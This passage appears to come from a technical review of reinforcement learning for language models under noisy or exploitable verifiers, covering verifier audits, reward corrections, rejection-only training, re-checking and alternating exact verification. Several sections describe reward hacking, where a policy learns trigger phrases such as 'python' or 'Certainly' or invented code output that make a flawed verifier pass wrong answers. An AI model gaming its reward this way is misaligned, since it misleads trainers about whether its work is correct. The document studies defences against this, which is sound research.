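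The audit should also cover rejected outputs, especially on problems with no passes. SWE-Gym shows how many of these problems may be mis-graded rather than hard. Zhang and colleagues repaired tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description, and accepted a repair only if the task then passed a repeat of the audit. They succeeded in 184 of 588 attempts and removed the other tasks. On the unrepaired tasks that they measured again, the model's pass count out of eight did not change. On repaired tasks it rose by 2.1 on average, and in one case a single added sentence raised it from zero to seven.

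A problem whose answer key is wrong and cannot be corrected should be removed from the training set, whatever its pass rate. A problem with a correct key that the policy never solves may become useful later. Postponing it loses little, because until then it contributes nothing under a perfect verifier, and under one that accepts some wrong answers it only adds noise or reinforces those answers.

#### Raising the solve rate first

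In the odds formula, multiplying the odds of a right output by ten improves precision exactly as much as dividing $\alpha$ by ten, and it may be much easier to do. A higher solve rate also gives each group more right passes. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that the signal-to-noise ratio of a GRPO update rises with the number of successes in the group, even when every verdict is correct, because a single success provides only one sample of what a right output looks like.

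In Hou's experiments, a one-billion-parameter model solved 0.08% of GSM8K problems when the prompt described the task without examples. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight answers would contain no right one. Hou estimated that 200 steps, or 6,400 groups, would yield about 40 informative groups. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the solve rate to 18.3%, and 80% of groups were then informative.

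Hou's grader was exact, but the effect of a small error rate can be estimated from the same figures. If 1% of wrong answers passed at random, the prompt without examples would produce about 530 mixed groups in 200 steps, and only about 40 of them would contain a right answer. Precision would be 7%, compared with 96% for the prompt with the three examples and the same verifier.

Training on easier problems first can have a similar effect. Budianu and Bejar reduced the weight of groups with few passes early in training and restored it gradually. At the start, a group of 16 needed four passes for full weight, and a group with one pass got 1/256 of full weight. With 10% of verdicts flipped, 81% of all-wrong groups contain a false pass, but only 7% contain four or more. In single runs, the change raised the one-attempt solve rate after noisy training from 29.8% to 41.9%, and it did almost no harm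 when the verdicts were correct. Budianu and Bejar suggest that by the time the weights returned to normal, the model had learned to solve some of the harder problems often enough for a false pass to matter less.

The second version compared each problem's estimated pass rate with the rate expected from false positives alone, and gave less weight to problems where it could not tell the two apart. In a simulated bandit with 10% flips, this lowered MaxRL's accuracy from 45.5% to 35.3%, because it also gave less weight to hard problems that had genuine successes. Pass-rate bands are unreliable for the same reason. The first version avoids part of this problem by relaxing its threshold.

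*Unlocking the Unsolvable* uses guidance from a teacher to obtain right answers on problems the model had failed 64 times, so the model can learn from them. A hint raises precision only if it makes right outputs more likely without also making false passes more likely. If a hint gives away the answer, the policy may copy it at the end of faulty reasoning, which is a false positive if the reasoning must also be right.

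The gain can also be smaller than the formula predicts, because a better policy makes mistakes that are harder to spot. In Zhou and colleagues' study, one judge passed 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from an 8-billion-parameter model and 83% of those from a stronger 32-billion-parameter model. Assuming no false negatives, if $\alpha$ rose by that much while the solve rate rose from 20% to 50%, precision would improve only from 44% to 55%. With a constant $\alpha$, it would reach 76%. The two rates come from different models, and a single policy may not change as much during training, but the difference is a reason to repeat the audit as the policy improves.

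Hints also make a mis-keyed problem worse if they come from the stored reference, because they lead the policy to the wrong answer and the verifier then passes that answer in group after group. The audit should therefore come before the hints.

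## Changing the training rule to suit the error

Auditing a verifier takes time, and some verifiers cannot be repaired. A trainer can instead keep the verdicts and change how the update uses them. If the error rates are known, a correction can undo the errors' average effect. If only one kind of verdict is trustworthy, the update can rely on that one.

### Undoing the average effect

Suppose the errors are random and the trainer knows $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections for this case. Their backward correction replaces the reward $r$ by

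$$\hat r=\frac{r-\alpha}{J},$$

which averages 1 for right outputs and 0 for wrong ones, as a perfect verifier's reward would. Their forward correction leaves the reward alone and sets the weight of each output directly, at $+\beta$ for a pass and $-(1-\beta)$ for a rejection. The table uses the rates from their main experiment with injected errors, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.2$.

| Rule | Pass | Rejection | Average for a right output | Average for a wrong output |
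|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 0/1 reward | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Backward | +1.29 | −0.14 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.7 |

The expected update depends only on the gap between the last two columns, which is 0.7, 1 and 0.7. On average, the forward correction pushes wrong outputs down and gives correct ones no push, which raises the solve rate just as pushing correct outputs up would.

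The forward rule needs only $\beta$ because a right output passes with probability $1-\beta$ and fails with probability $\beta$, so its two weights cancel on average whatever $\alpha$ is. The false-positive rate $\alpha$ affects only the size of the gap between right and wrong outputs, and adjusting the learning rate can compensate for that. The expected direction does not depend on $\beta$ either, because the forward weight is the reward minus the constant $1-\beta$, and subtracting any constant leaves the expected update unchanged. This explains why accuracy hardly moved when Cai and colleagues gave the forward rule wrong estimates of $\beta$, from 0.1 to 0.3. The backward rule did worse when they overestimated the rates, since it divides by $J$.

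Group normalization would cancel both corrections, so Cai and colleagues bypass it. For the backward rule, they subtract the average corrected reward of the other outputs in the group. This removes the $\alpha$ in the numerator and leaves mean-centring multiplied by $1/J$. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* describes the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. Multiplying by $1/J$ also restores the balance between the reward and the drift penalty, since random errors make the penalty $1/J$ times as strong relative to the reward.

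The forward rule uses a fixed baseline of $1-\beta$, which suits problems the policy nearly always solves. On a problem the policy never solves, the pass rate is 0.1 but the baseline is 0.8. The average squared weight is then 0.58, compared with 0.09 for a baseline equal to the pass rate, so the forward rule adds about six times as much noise.

Both corrections brought the performance of models trained with injected random errors close to that of models trained on correct verdicts. Cai and colleagues also tried errors that depend on the output, using a hash of each output to decide its verdict. They passed 20% of wrong outputs and rejected 5% of right outputs in some formats and 45% in others. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one.

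A 14-point gain is surprising for rules that do not identify which verdicts are wrong. The corrected runs also drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and that change or the different step size may account for much of the gain. Running Dr. GRPO on the same errors would show how much of the gain they explain. The test also contained no false positives that the policy could learn to trigger.

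El Mansouri and colleagues use the same approach and let the error rates differ between problems. For Dr. GRPO, their correction makes the expected gradient exactly equal to the one correct verdicts would give. The correction must be the backward formula, because no other function of a 0/1 verdict averages 1 for right outputs and 0 for wrong ones. For GRPO, they use an approximation that divides by an estimate of the reward standard deviation that correct verdicts would have given.

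That estimate has an awkward consequence for lone passes. If it comes from the group's own pass rate $k/G$, the estimated solve rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{k/G-\alpha}{J}.$$

With one pass in a group of eight and no false negatives, the pass has a weight of 2.65 when the false-positive rate $\alpha$ is 0, 3.4 when $\alpha=0.05$ and 5.9 when $\alpha=0.1$. Above $\alpha=0.125$, the estimated solve rate is negative and must be clipped. The correction therefore gives a lone pass more weight as $\alpha$ rises, even though the pass is less likely to be right. It restores the average size of the update, which false positives had shrunk, but does not improve the precision of the passes.

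El Mansouri and colleagues first tested the method on random flips with known rates. It recovered the lost accuracy, and Llama-3.2-1B finished above its clean baseline, which they suggest may be a regularization effect. They then used an existing reward model, whose errors may not be random, and estimated its flip rates from data. The correction improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code.

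Neither method suits an error that grows during training. If the policy learns to output a trigger such as "python", $\alpha$ rises towards 1 and $J$ falls towards 0, so rates measured before training become wrong. Dividing by the true $J$ would then mostly amplify noise, because the reward would barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Learning only from rejections

If a verifier never rejects a right output, $\beta=0$ and the forward correction gives passes a weight of 0 and rejections a weight of −1, so the policy learns only from rejections. Xu and colleagues (not the group behind TinyV) develop this idea as negative-only policy optimization, or NOPO, for verifiers whose rejections are reliable but whose passes are not. They treat a passed output as unlabelled, meaning it might be right or wrong.

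A rejected output $y$ in a group with $k$ passes gets the weight

$$-\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{2\rho^{\tau}}{1+\rho^{\tau}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the untrained model. A passed output gets zero. The second factor is 1 at the start of training and shrinks as the output becomes rarer than it was in the untrained model, so the update does not keep suppressing it forever. With the setting they use, $\tau=0.1$, it falls to one half only when the output is about 59,000 times less probable than before. The factor $k/G$ switches the update off when every output fails, which avoids the problem with all-failed groups described earlier.

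At the start of training, a rejected output therefore gets exactly the weight it would get from Dr. GRPO, $-k/G$. NOPO amounts to Dr. GRPO without the positive half, plus a gradual brake. Its expected update can be worked out from this. Since the number of other passes is independent of the output in question,

$$\mathbb E[\hat g]=\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)\,q\,\nabla q,$$

before the brake takes effect. Dr. GRPO's expected update is the same without the factor $q$. On each problem, then, NOPO moves the policy in the same average direction as the rule it replaces, towards a higher pass rate, and more slowly where passes are rare. This includes any wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. They gain probability as training pushes the rejected outputs down, although no update rewards them directly.

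Dr. GRPO and NOPO differ in how they weight the outputs within a single group. In a group of 16 with one false pass, Dr. GRPO gives that pass a weight of 0.94. NOPO gives it a weight of 0 and spreads a total weight of −0.94 across the 15 rejected outputs, all of which are wrong if rejections are reliable.

Xu and colleagues tested three types of verifier, all with the systematic errors of real partial checks:

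- **Public unit tests.** On the programming sets TACO, CodeContests and LiveCodeBench, training used only the tests shown with the problem. CodeContests has 1.9 of these per problem on average, and the full suite has 12.
- **Constraint checks.** On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the verifier checked that an answer had the right format and used allowed values, but ignored the clues.
- **A language model looking for errors.** On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the untrained model itself searched each solution for a concrete mistake and rejected it only if it found one.

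The first two types never reject a right output, because they check conditions that every right output meets. Of the outputs the language model rejected, 95.8% were wrong. The next table gives the figures for Qwen3-4B. Accuracy is the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts, judged by the full tests or the reference answer.

| Benchmark | Wrong outputs that pass ($\alpha$) | Passes that are wrong | Untrained | GRPO | NOPO |
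|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 12.1% | 64.5% | 13.6% | 15.9% | 19.5% |
| CodeContests | 8.7% | 20.7% | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.8% | 24.0% | 34.4% | 36.2% | 39.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 65.2% | 73.0% | 71.3% | 74.4% | 79.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 87.5% | 46.3% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 75.3% |

NOPO beat GRPO on all five benchmarks, and on four of the five when the model was Qwen3-8B. The gain was close to zero on OlympiadBench, where the verifier caught only about one in eight wrong solutions and so left NOPO little to learn from.

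The comparison depends heavily on the choice of 16 attempts. With a single attempt on CodeContests, the untrained model solved 25.0% of problems, the model trained with NOPO 26.9% and the one trained with GRPO 37.2%. With 512 attempts, the figures were 51.1%, 67.0% and 48.5%, so GRPO went from first to last. GRPO learned from the passes, a fifth of which were wrong, and became far more accurate per attempt, while NOPO kept the policy varied enough to solve more problems given many attempts. On this evidence, GRPO is the better choice when only one answer will be used.

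The main results also come from models trained and tested on the same problems, although training never used the full verdicts. In a more convincing transfer test, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on CodeContests and tested it on three other programming sets. The untrained model averaged 23.7% in 16 attempts, GRPO 23.3% and NOPO 29.5%. Training mainly on rejections can also become unstable because the policy's entropy may diverge in long runs, so Xu and colleagues stopped at 150 steps and kept the last checkpoint before any divergence.

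NOPO, which learns only from rejected answers, would be a poor choice for the answer-matching verifiers common in mathematics. In the TinyV data, 38.5% of the answers that one such verifier rejected were correct, so much of NOPO's training would make correct answers less likely.

### Reducing the weight of lone passes

A milder change keeps the reward for passes but limits how much any one pass counts. Dr. GRPO partly does this by not dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) reweight advantages by how evenly the group is split between passes and failures, arguing that false positives distort unbalanced groups most.

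A trainer could also cap the weight, but the cap has to scale the whole group so that the weights still sum to zero. With a cap of 1, the lone pass would get +1 and each of the seven rejections −0.14. If the cap applied only to the pass, the rejections would keep a combined weight of −2.65, and the update would mostly lower the probability of the rejected outputs without specifying which outputs should become more likely.

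If the one answer that passed is correct, this slows learning. The group contributes 38% of what it would have under GRPO, so the policy needs about 2.6 such groups to make the same progress on that problem. The slowdown affects the hardest problems, the ones on which Dr. GRPO stalled in the earlier simulation.

The cap helps the rest of the batch by shrinking the large, noisy updates from problems the policy cannot solve. It does not make learning on a very hard problem more reliable, because it shrinks the updates from correct and false lone passes by the same factor.

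The right discount depends on precision, the share of passes that are correct. With a solve rate of 1% and $\alpha=0.05$, precision is about 17%, so a pass is worth about 17% of a certain one, and the lone pass should get about 0.45 instead of 2.65. With $\alpha=0$, every pass is correct, and the same discount would throw away 83% of the learning. The trainer cannot compute precision without knowing the solve rate, which is hard to estimate for rarely solved problems.

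Budianu and Bejar used the policy's confidence to guess which verdicts were wrong. From each group of attempts, they dropped the passing attempt to which the policy gave the lowest probability and the failing attempt to which it gave the highest. In single runs with 10% of verdicts flipped at random, this raised single-attempt accuracy from 29.8% to 47.0%. But the chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts fell from 74.0% to 70.0%, because the filter also discarded rare genuine successes.

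Giving less weight to lone passes helps little against systematic errors. As noted earlier, training with a "python" trigger followed the same pattern under Dr. GRPO. Once the trigger is common, false passes are no longer alone in their groups.

### Checking the passes again

A more expensive verifier can re-check some of the verdicts, and the cost depends on which ones. For example, a hard problem with a solve rate of 1%, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0$ has a pass rate $q$ of about 0.06. An easy problem might have a solve rate of 80%, $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.16$. With 1,000 outputs for each problem, an error-free second verifier would find the following numbers of errors.

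| Outputs re-checked | Hard problem: calls | Errors found | Easy problem: calls | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All passes | 60 | 50 | 672 | 0 |
| All rejections | 940 | 0 | 328 | 128 |
| A random tenth of the rejections | 94 | 0 | 33 | 13 |

If the second verifier costs 20 times as much as the first, re-checking passes on the hard problem raises the cost per output from 1 to 2.2. Re-checking rejections raises it to 19.8, almost as much as using the second verifier for everything. Re-checking passes therefore costs least when precision is worst, and costs more as the policy improves and $q$ rises.

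The second verifier will usually make errors too. Suppose it passes 5% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones, independently of the first. Of the 60 passes on the hard problem, about 9 right and 2.5 wrong ones remain, so precision rises from 17% to 78%. Youden's index falls from 0.95 to 0.90 because the second verifier rejects some right outputs. But the variance of the reward falls to a fifth of its previous value, and training needs less than a quarter as many outputs to estimate the update equally reliably. If the second verifier could also overturn the first one's rejections, it would pass 47 more wrong outputs and nearly double $\alpha$.

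Budianu and Bejar call a rule of this kind an agreement gate, in which an output counts as a success only if a language-model judge also accepts it. If the first verifier passes a share $\alpha$ of wrong outputs and the judge a share $\alpha'$, the combined false-positive rate is

$$c\,\alpha+(1-c)\,\alpha\alpha',$$

where $c$ measures how far the two verifiers make the same mistakes. At $c=1$ the judge is useless, which is the danger with systematic errors: two language models may fall for the same phrase.

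The gate was tested with random flips, in a simulated bandit and on recorded outputs, but no language model was trained with it. On the recorded outputs, a simulated judge with a 10% error rate cut the share of MaxRL's weight on false positives by a factor of about seven. A real 7-billion-parameter judge, which accepted about a quarter of wrong outputs, cut it by a factor of about 2.5.

Cai and colleagues instead use TinyV to re-check a random 10% of the outputs that a rule-based checker rejected, and any output that TinyV accepts becomes a pass. These calls also provide a running estimate of $\beta$ for the forward correction. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, TinyV overturned 23% to 27% of the rejections it re-checked, using about 8,000 calls per run.

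The errors here came from the real checker, so they were systematic. Appeals alone scored 1.5 to 1.8 points below the plain checker on three of four models and 0.4 points above it on the fourth. Only a tenth of the rejections were appealed, so about 90% of the false negatives remained, which may explain why the results fall short of the gains from TinyV reported earlier. Appeals combined with the forward correction beat the plain checker on all four models, by 1.4 to 2.4 points. As before, the correction also replaced group normalization, so the gain may not come from the estimate of $\beta$.

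### Alternating with an exact verifier

A trainer can also use an exact verifier for a whole step now and then, instead of re-checking selected outputs. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested this on the arithmetic task with planted systematic errors. When the error led to a plateau, using the exact verifier once every 10 steps was mostly enough to keep the solve rate rising, though with a delay. When the error led to a collapse, the same schedule only slowed the decline, and preventing the collapse required the exact verifier on every second step.

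In most cases the policy kept using the trigger, and the false-positive rate still rose to 1. But once every output passes the imperfect verifier, all the advantages in the steps that use it are zero. Only the exact steps then change the policy, and they reward correct arithmetic, so the model learns to combine the trigger with right answers. "Certainly" fits easily into a correct solution, which is probably why rare exact steps are enough for that trigger. Invented code output does not fit easily into a correct solution, and most steps reinforce it before the imperfect verifier stops giving a signal.

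The trigger earns a reward in 90% of steps when every tenth step is exact, and in 50% when every second step is. This agrees with the earlier runs, in which the models did not exploit "python" when it earned a reward only half of the time.

Egashira and colleagues did not test a defence that would need fewer exact checks, in which an exact verifier re-checks a random half of the passes. "python" would also earn its reward only half of the time under this defence. Using the exact verifier on every second step sends it 50% of all outputs, whereas re-checking half of the passes would send it 10% when the pass rate $q$ is 20% and 45% when $q$ is 90%.
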